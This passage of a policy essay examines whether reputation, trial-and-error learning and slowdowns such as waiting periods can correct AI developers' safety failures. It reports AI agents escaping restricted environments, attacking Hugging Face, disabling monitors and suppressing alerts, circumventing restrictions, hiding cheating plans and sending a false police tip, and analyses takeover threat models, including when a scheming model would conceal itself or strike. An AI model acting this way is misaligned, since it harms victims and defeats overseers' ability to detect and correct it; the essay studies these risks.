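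Official inquiries came after the first round of changes, so they can't explain it, although OpenAI may have expected them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent the company 16 questions in September. He called it reckless that the company kept testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from other lawmakers. The FTC's subpoenas of 14 October each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as records of the incidents (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*).

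A later incident suggests that OpenAI had sped up detecting problems more than stopping them. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped its restricted environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The state says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. If so, detection was far faster than in May, but stopping the run still depended on people, who took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts. It isn't clear whether this alert was in that category.

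Seeing OpenAI's trouble did not keep other companies from having similar trouble. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false tip about a murder to the police in Philadelphia, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### Checking a company's account

Reputation depends on what outsiders can find out, and a company controls most of the evidence about its own failures. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. But the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited their investigation to the period from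 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. An outsider would most need to study these to learn why OpenAI missed the warnings and whether its fixes will work.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety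 Board has after an accident, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. METR itself has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

California's complaint raises a more basic doubt about how many failures the public hears of. The state says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).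 OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and is cooperating with the state.

Reputation is a much weaker deterrent if outsiders learn of only a third of failures. In the example without a race, the deterrent would fall from 45 to about 30, barely as much as the company gains by cutting the corner.

Punishing every failure that becomes public could make this worse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supported his case partly with OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that some of its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses $40 million if it admits a failure. If it hides the failure, it has a 30% chance of being discovered and losing $100 million. Hiding the failure loses only $30 million on average, so the company hides it. If a court or the public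 added a $50 million penalty for concealment, the average loss from hiding would rise to $45 million, and the company would do better to admit the failure. OpenAI's researchers used similar reasoning when they rewarded models for honest confessions separately from success at the task.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that reputation can reward responsible practices as well as punish failures. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a responsible practice and benefits from it, which pushes its competitors to adopt it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice,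 and that he has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media.

Other companies can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to oversee the whole industry. Amodei adds that the race to the top doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Reputation could plausibly correct AI developers through recruitment, because a few experts can matter a great deal to an AI company and they understand the work better than most customers do. In the deterrence condition, they raise both the chance of exposure and the damage it does to the company. But the evidence that this effect is strong is Amodei's own account of how his competitors reacted, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Recruitment pressure also works best on practices that candidates can see before joining. A company can announce a safety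 team much more easily than it can prove that the team can stop a launch.

Critics of Anthropic have long argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier speeds up the race it hopes to improve. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead. The record can't settle the argument, because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic.

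Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. The attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors convinced him that companies had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a more capable group of agents with similar motives could have done catastrophic damage, and said that every leading AI company should act as though the incident had happened to it.

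His first proposal was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, much like employees have, to check whether the companies keep their commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. This is a reasonable example of a practice spreading, though the incident and government pressure probably also helped.

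Embedded evaluators could supply the quick, reliable evidence that reputation depends on in a race. They would have to be free to look where they want and publish what they find, and METR didn't have that freedom when it assessed Anthropic. By November, Amodei was also proposing legislation, which suggests that he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough without it.

### Promises to pause

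A company can stake its reputation in advance by promising to stop if its models become too dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards the policy required. This promise is fairly demanding because unfinished safeguards are enough to trigger it.

Amodei's position in November 2026 was looser. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check this condition the way they can check whether a safeguard exists, because it depends on what the company believes.

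In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version explicitly allowed it to relax those requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the decision, and still be more protective than the competitor.

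The argument for such exceptions is sensible. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a company that holds back prevents less harm but gives up just as much. But if every company has the same exception, the least careful company can loosen everyone's standards.

Public promises have some force because breaking one openly is embarrassing. But a company that foresees this can rewrite the promise before it has to keep it, which usually attracts less attention. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that companies will sometimes stop valuable training voluntarily. However, OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, while a pause pledge is supposed to take effect before the damage.

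### Whether customers punish unsafe companies

Nobody appears to have measured how many customers, if any, left OpenAI because of the attack, but there are reasons to expect few. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked, which would mean that businesses using ChatGPT lost nothing. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, also thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to its restricted cybersecurity programme.

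A dissatisfied customer would also have had trouble finding a clearly safer supplier. After California sued, OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Reputation is a weak corrective for a fault that all companies share, because customers choose between companies and each loses very little business. An attack carried out by AI agents may even attract customers by showing how capable the agents are.

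Governments can punish developers in ways that customers don't. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, far too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, and California is also asking it to take any profits from the risky practices and order changes in how OpenAI works. Such an order could matter much more than the penalties, but the state filed the suit four months after the attack. In the example of a race for a decisive lead, that would already be too late to deter the company.

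## Failures that cannot be corrected afterwards

Lawsuits, lost customers and new safeguards come after a failure. They can make the next failure less likely, but only if people survive the first one and learn the right lesson from it. People have had that chance with most technologies, and much of the dispute over fast AI progress is about whether they will have it with very capable AI.

### The case for learning by trial

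In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for letting small failures happen. He compared two ways of handling danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and acting before they do damage, as when a regulator bans a drug until its maker proves it safe. Resilience means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his other names for these approaches, "trial without error" and "trial and error".

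Wildavsky thought resilience usually made people safer. A regulator can only prevent the dangers it has thought of, while small failures reveal dangers that nobody predicted. For example, a short power cut can show a hospital that its backup generator doesn't work. Without one, the hospital may not find out until a storm cuts its power for a week.

He did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had argued that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from.

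OpenAI applies the case for resilience to AI in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company writes that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated weak systems with great caution, as practice, and at first held back its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a related strategy, arguing that developers can learn to catch and fix a misaligned model even if they can't reliably avoid building one.

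Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's statement tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is strongest for dangers that would do irreversible damage the first time they appeared, because a company can't use a release to find out about those.

Trial and error makes AI safer only under three conditions:

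1. People notice the failure.
2. They survive it and can still correct the system.
3. The fix also works on more capable systems.

### Noticing the failure

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where people quickly noticed a model misbehaving. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods, and let some staff use it under monitoring. The model soon did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Once, it was told to post some results only in the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website.

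OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each task as a whole and can pause it. Then it restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine if the command hadn't timed out, so the rating may partly reflect luck.

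Leaded petrol is the opposite case. Wentworth (2022) points out in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that it solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly, and that no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed the harm. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, and the public's use of the fuel was roughly such a test.

AI could do slow harm of this kind too, for instance by gradually making its users worse at judging evidence. The number of new model generations that arrive before anyone sees the harm is

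delay before the harm becomes visible / time between generations

Suppose the harm takes 18 months to show. A company that releases a new generation every nine months will have released two more by then. A company that releases one every three months will have released six, all of which may share the flaw. Researchers would also find it harder to work out which model caused the harm, because most people would have used several. AI can speed up the analysis, but it can't make the harm appear sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to learn how much of their AI's persuasive effect would last.

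Releasing models less often doesn't solve this if each release is a bigger jump, because capability would still rise just as far in the 18 months before anyone noticed.

People can also miss a failure because they never ask the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, and they share it online without asking whether it could be dangerous. Asking the model would have revealed that the generator was easy to turn into a bomb.

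An AI could suggest better questions, but people would still have to judge its answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord with two AI advisers. One warns that an enemy's strange powder will explode, and the other says it lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right. He could mix the powder himself, but he would have to follow instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

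Automated auditing tools such as Petri help with part of this problem, but they won't reveal harms that take years to develop, because their test conversations last only a few minutes.

### Fixes that teach concealment

A developer may also notice a failure and respond in a way that hides the next one. Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also learn to write programs that fail without sending a message. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before.

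Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards answers people rate highly, has the same weakness. Like Bowkis and colleagues, he expects the faults that raters overlook to remain. This doesn't require intentional deception, so even a weak model can learn to look better than it is.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans. Other researchers later found that a model's written reasoning can become misleading even if developers penalise only its final answers. A model that learns to give harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning as well.

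A developer may not be able to tell from its own figures whether retraining has reduced a model's cheating or only taught the model to hide it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks and a reviewer catches 80 of those cases. After retraining, the reviewer catches only 8, a 90% drop. If the reviewer still catches 80% of the cheating, the model now cheats in 10 tasks. But if the model has only learned to avoid what this reviewer notices, it may still cheat in 100 tasks, with 92 cases going undetected.

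The developer can tell these cases apart with a second detection method that wasn't used in training, such as examining the model's internal activity. This works best if used sparingly, because a company that keeps retraining until a model passes the second check is selecting for models that pass, and some may pass only because the check misses their faults. Companies that release models more often would make their independent checks unreliable sooner, unless they also developed new checks faster.

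Some fixes do address the cause of a failure. OpenAI found that its long-running model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them helped it stay within bounds for longer. A fix like this should be more reliable than a penalty for being caught, because it improves an ability the model needs to behave well.

### Surviving the failure

OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted in public, but other people had already seen them. The results described a better way to train a small language model, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public competition later cited them. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the method and credited its source. The method was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, OpenAI would have been just as unable to make everyone forget it.

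A failure can also destroy the means of correcting it. In 1982, NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software to help manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so the engineers lost contact and couldn't send a fix. An AI agent that disables its monitors would cause a similar problem. OpenAI has already reported agents that could do this, although people still had other ways to regain control.

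The worst such failure would be an AI takeover, after which people could correct nothing. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examines when a takeover would become possible. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a position from which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Can people prevent AI from getting it? |
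|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Yes, if everyone else stays strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents working together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents each seizing power within a short time, without a shared plan | Harder still, because keeping the agents from communicating isn't enough |
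| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each agent |

Agents could act at about the same time without planning to. A war might give many of them the same opportunity, or one agent's attempt might encourage others to join in.

Time matters most for correlated failures. If an agent escapes human control every six months and people need three months to contain it, they will contain each one before the next escapes. If faster growth brings an escape every six weeks and containment still takes three months, about two agents will be loose at any time. People might have survived each of these failures separately but not all of them together.

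### Whether a fix carries over

Developers have some evidence that fixes can work on larger models. In Chen and colleagues' study, automated researchers found training methods, some of which worked on larger models, although even those models were fairly small.

OpenAI's long-running model shows how a safeguard can stop working. Restrictions had appeared to hold mainly because earlier models stopped when they ran into one. The new model kept trying until it found a weakness. The company had also relied on checking actions one at a time, but the new model could combine steps that each looked acceptable into something its users would never have approved.

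A fix may also fail to reach other parts of the same company. OpenAI published its account of this model on 20 July 2026 and presented it as a success for iterative deployment. The next day it admitted that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test. The lessons from its staff's use of one model had not made its testing safe.

France's defences in the Second World War are a much larger example of a lesson that didn't carry over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses them in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have been excellent in that war. French generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops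 there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell.

Yudkowsky points out that the invasion of France was continuous, with one battalion following another. France still had no time to learn from the first battalion and build better defences before the next one came. Gradual change lets people correct their mistakes only if they can do so faster than the danger advances.

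Faster capability growth gives researchers less time to find out whether a fix worked before developers rely on it for the next model, though it doesn't make the fix less likely to work on a model twice as capable.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky has argued for years that AI will eventually fail all three conditions. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has five main premises:

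1. AI will at some point become able to kill everyone or take permanent control if it tries.
2. If it does so, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake and try again.
3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on AI that can't yet do this.
4. The test and the real situation will differ in important ways. For example, an AI that reasons well will know whether an attempt would succeed.
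5. When people don't understand a problem well, their first solutions usually fail under conditions harsher than they tested.

Therefore the methods will probably fail when failure is fatal. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. They may be honest with the ten dollars because stealing so little isn't worth it.

He allows that developers may learn something from weaker AI, but doubts they will learn enough. He uses "one try" to mean the whole effort, in the sense that France fought many battles but had only one chance to win the war.

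Having only one try doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Each side in a war has only one chance to win it, and one of them usually does. Carlsmith makes a similar point about drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake, but it almost certainly doesn't, so there is no reason to worry. He also notes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising under similar conditions with less at stake.

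Yudkowsky replies that space engineers understood the conditions in space far better than anyone understands AI models, but they still lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993. The argument therefore depends mostly on its last two premises, about how different the real situation will be and how well people will understand it.

Wentworth reaches a related conclusion by a different route:

1. If people can see AI's problems and keep trying until they fix them, humanity probably survives.
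2. So if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because trial and error failed in some way.
3. People who want to reduce that risk should therefore concentrate on the ways it could fail.

This is useful advice for choosing research topics, but it doesn't establish how likely trial and error is to fail. The first premise is also too optimistic, because people can see a problem and still not fix it, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether trial and error works can also change, because researchers can sometimes turn a problem they can't safely test into one they can, for example by deliberately training a small model to deceive and checking whether their methods expose it.

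### How much warning people would get

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an AI alignment researcher, is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times. Developers could then learn something about each generation of models from the one before. If models developed a tendency to hide and pursue forbidden goals, it would cause increasingly large accidents long before any model could kill everyone.

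The book describes a model that turns dangerous during a single training run of 16 hours on 200,000 chips. The reviewer doesn't believe an alignment method would work before such a run and fail completely after it. The reviewer would also expect superintelligence to take longer to arrive if it required an entirely new approach rather than larger versions of existing models.

The reviewer accepts that AI will eventually run so much of the world's infrastructure that it could cause extinction if all the models turned malicious at once. Critics who replied to the review accept that capability may grow smoothly. They disagree with the reviewer about whether behaviour will change smoothly too, and about how much people can learn about the next generation of models from the current one.

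Behaviour can change abruptly even when capability doesn't. Suppose a model has a hidden goal and would gain *G* by taking over but lose *L* if it failed. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile for it when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is ten times *L*, the model will try as soon as its chance of success passes about 9%. As long as capability grows smoothly, the first attempt will probably fail, and people will get a warning. If *L* is nine times *G*, the model will behave perfectly until its chance of success reaches 90%, and people will probably get no warning.

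Faster growth has two opposite effects. A model that will soon be replaced has less to lose by acting now, which lowers *L* and makes an early, clumsy attempt more likely. One commenter on the review suggested that a model might try with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger models to follow. But if developers take larger steps, the chance of success might jump from 5% in one generation to 60% in the next. Even a model willing to try at 10% would then make its first attempt with a 60% chance of success.

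A model also loses less by waiting if it doesn't mind a successor taking over instead. The reviewer thinks a model is unlikely to develop a hidden goal, care only about taking over the world, and identify so closely with later models that it would wait for them. Another commenter was less confident. If every scheming model above capability level *X* can hide reliably, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*, researchers could catch and study only the schemers below *X*, which might differ in important ways from the ones that can hide.

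Between *X* and *Y*, developers would have no new examples of scheming to learn from. They would need other evidence, such as signs of concealment in a model's internal activity, and faster growth would leave them less time to find it.

Existing models can provide some evidence about who is right. When the reviewer asked what would change the critics' expectations, one answered that before developers build anything more capable, they should get failure rates close to zero on problems within current models' abilities, such as lying in written reasoning or deleting users' code. The critic didn't think this would prove that the methods would work on superintelligence. Developers aren't ready by that standard, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were still breaking out of their restrictions in the autumn of 2026.

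Those incidents support the side taken by a reviewer of the book in Lawfare, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled the open question of what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The incidents are evidence that models make visible mistakes before they become capable enough to do irreparable damage. But the reviewer admits that developers could see many warnings, explain each one away and "still end up in a very bad place".

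## Whether slowing capability growth gives correction an advantage

Slowing capability growth would give developers more time to investigate a warning before the next model arrived, which would make the warning harder to explain away. But it could also slow correction, and a company that slows down may just fall behind others that don't.

The correction-time model gives a rough idea of what a slowdown would do. In the earlier example with doubled rates, capability grows by 28 points a year and a flaw takes 45 days to correct, with 30 days spent on work at human pace and 15 on work that AI has made twice as fast. If a government then halves the growth rate, the result depends on whether the people correcting flaws still get as much help from AI.

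| Case | Growth (points a year) | Days to correct a flaw | Rise in capability meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 28 | 45 | 3.45 points |
| Slower growth, same help from AI | 14 | 45 | 1.73 points |
| Slower growth, no speed-up from AI | 14 | 60 | 2.30 points |

Even when capability growth and correction both slow down, capability rises less before the flaw is fixed, because people need 30 days either way. But the flaw lasts 60 days instead of 45, which is worse if it does steady harm.

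The example leaves out what happens when the slowdown ends and what everyone else does in the meantime, both of which matter a great deal to opponents of slowing.

### The 2023 case against a pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that proposals like this would make a catastrophe more likely.

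Belrose argues that alignment research depends on feedback. People almost never get a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to try ideas on real models, see what goes wrong and adjust. A pause would have confined them to models no more capable than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. With little new to test, research would have stalled. Belrose thinks research had also stalled before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments.

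Later events support much of this. Most of what researchers now know about deception and test awareness comes from models that didn't exist in 2023. But needing capable models to study doesn't justify building them at any speed. In an early forum post, Hobbhahn and Räuker likened speeding up AI so that safety methods can be tested on stronger models to gain-of-function research, in which biologists may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Such research can teach biologists a lot, but it also risks an accident.

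Belrose also worried that capability would jump when a pause ended. Most proposals would have stopped companies from training stronger models while chip makers kept improving their chips. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, AI systems would run at least 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times as fast after twenty. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang, and companies could use all of it at once when the pause ended. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from jumps, because they leave people too little time to evaluate a system and correct it.

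A large hardware overhang takes years to build. At the same rate, chips improve by only about 3% in six weeks and 7% in 90 days. Ideas can accumulate faster. If a company stops training large models but keeps looking for better methods on small ones, it can apply everything it finds to its next large model.

Belrose's worry about jumps in capability can also be a reason to slow down. In 2023 Belrose expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. If AI now helps companies build its successors faster and faster, capability could jump even without a pause.

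### A year now or half a year later

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, another forum post from around that time, criticised the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He had argued that avoiding a useful training technique would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then have to adjust more abruptly. Christiano answered with a simple calculation.

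Suppose something makes AI look a year more advanced today. Christiano found it plausible that this would bring forward the overall timeline by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time of their own. Safety researchers would lose a year now but get half a year back later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. If a year of safety work is worth *N* now and *L* later, the net effect is

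0.5 × *L* − *N*

The two sides balance when *L* is twice *N*. A slowdown does the reverse, adding a year now and removing half a year later.

Christiano thought later years were much more useful, because people invest more in safety as a danger approaches and have better systems to study. He considered most of the safety community's work at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference might be smaller. If *L* were ten times *N*, speeding up by a year would gain the equivalent of four present years.

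But the ratio shrinks as dangerous AI gets closer, because the present year becomes more valuable. If *L* is only 1.5 times *N*, speeding up loses the equivalent of a quarter of a year. Christiano thought that faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. He guessed that the world would probably be in a better position if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. He thought further acceleration in 2023 was probably harmful, but less so than it would seem if you ignored the half-year that comes back. He said he might change his mind if really good safety work turned out to begin only when researchers had systems in which they could study the dangers.

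The half-year is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If only a quarter of a year came back, later years would have to be worth four times as much. The forum post gives an example of a long-lasting overhang. For a few years, not many people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when asked to reason step by step. Once this became widely known, companies trained models to do it, and the models became significantly more capable. A developer who had publicised the trick early would have sped up AI considerably, and safety researchers might have got little of that time back.

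### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September 2026, Amodei made a similar argument about timing. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because people couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thought current models gave researchers far more to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time to improve alignment.

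In Christiano's terms, Amodei thinks *N* has risen a great deal. He also thinks little time may be left. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a much weaker request than a slowdown, since they wanted governments to be able to slow AI if they had to. They also pointed out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing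 down alone.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, wrote in August that the request rested on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good way to deal with that danger. They found strong evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but weaker evidence that it is learning which experiments are worth running. They also thought it was still unclear how much automation was speeding up AI progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came later.

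Fist and Khan concluded that the government should prepare to slow AI, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They report that OpenAI's official account also supported the employees' statement. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

### A waiting period for new models

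On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legal requirement that a company that trained a significantly more capable model wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of its successors. A government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. During those days, it will use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

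This exemption means that a waiting period could both slow capability growth and speed up correction. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 56 days. With a 14-day wait, safety researchers could always use the newest model, but capability researchers could use it only three quarters of the time. If progress sped up to a new model every 28 days, that share would fall to half. With a 60-day wait, capability researchers would always be at least one model behind at the slower pace and at least two behind at the faster one. The rule therefore has more effect when growth is faster.

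A wait doesn't delay progress by its full length, because capability researchers can keep working with older models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives modelled estimates of the delay. The table shows the medians.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
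|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland assumes that the 14-day wait applies throughout AI's takeoff. He assumes that the law requiring the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland warns that his estimates are highly uncertain.

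If the estimates are roughly right, the law would add less than half a year, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To get that much time, the agency would have to extend the waits, or governments would have to slow AI in other ways as well.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called Anthropic's 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that AI would reach a point where Anthropic could no longer stop it after six more generations of Claude, which he thinks may be far too many, and that all progress would stop during each wait. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, which is three to six times as long as the delays in Lifland's model. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from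 90 km/h to 50, and after the November essay he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Häggström's calculation leaves out what people could learn during each wait. If they found a flaw in a model before it helped design its successor, they could keep the flaw from affecting the successor. Fourteen days is probably too short for much of this work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered the roughly eight weeks OpenAI took to contain its misbehaving agents after first noticing them.

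### A delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

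In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic continues its research. By January it will have better methods for the training run, so it can make up most of the lost time.

The delay could still be useful if Anthropic corrects more flaws in the meantime. Mynavi News reports several changes:

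- In recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. It is moving more than 100 others.
- It began requiring tightly restricted computer clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.
- It is improving protection against theft of the model's weights (the parameters it learns in training).
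- It is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks) to improve alignment.

Moving staff should slow capability research and speed up correction, and the effect could last much longer than six weeks. Better security is particularly valuable before training begins, because a company can't take back weights that somebody has already copied.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, so the news was partly old. The piece still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

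The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, which may explain the rise.

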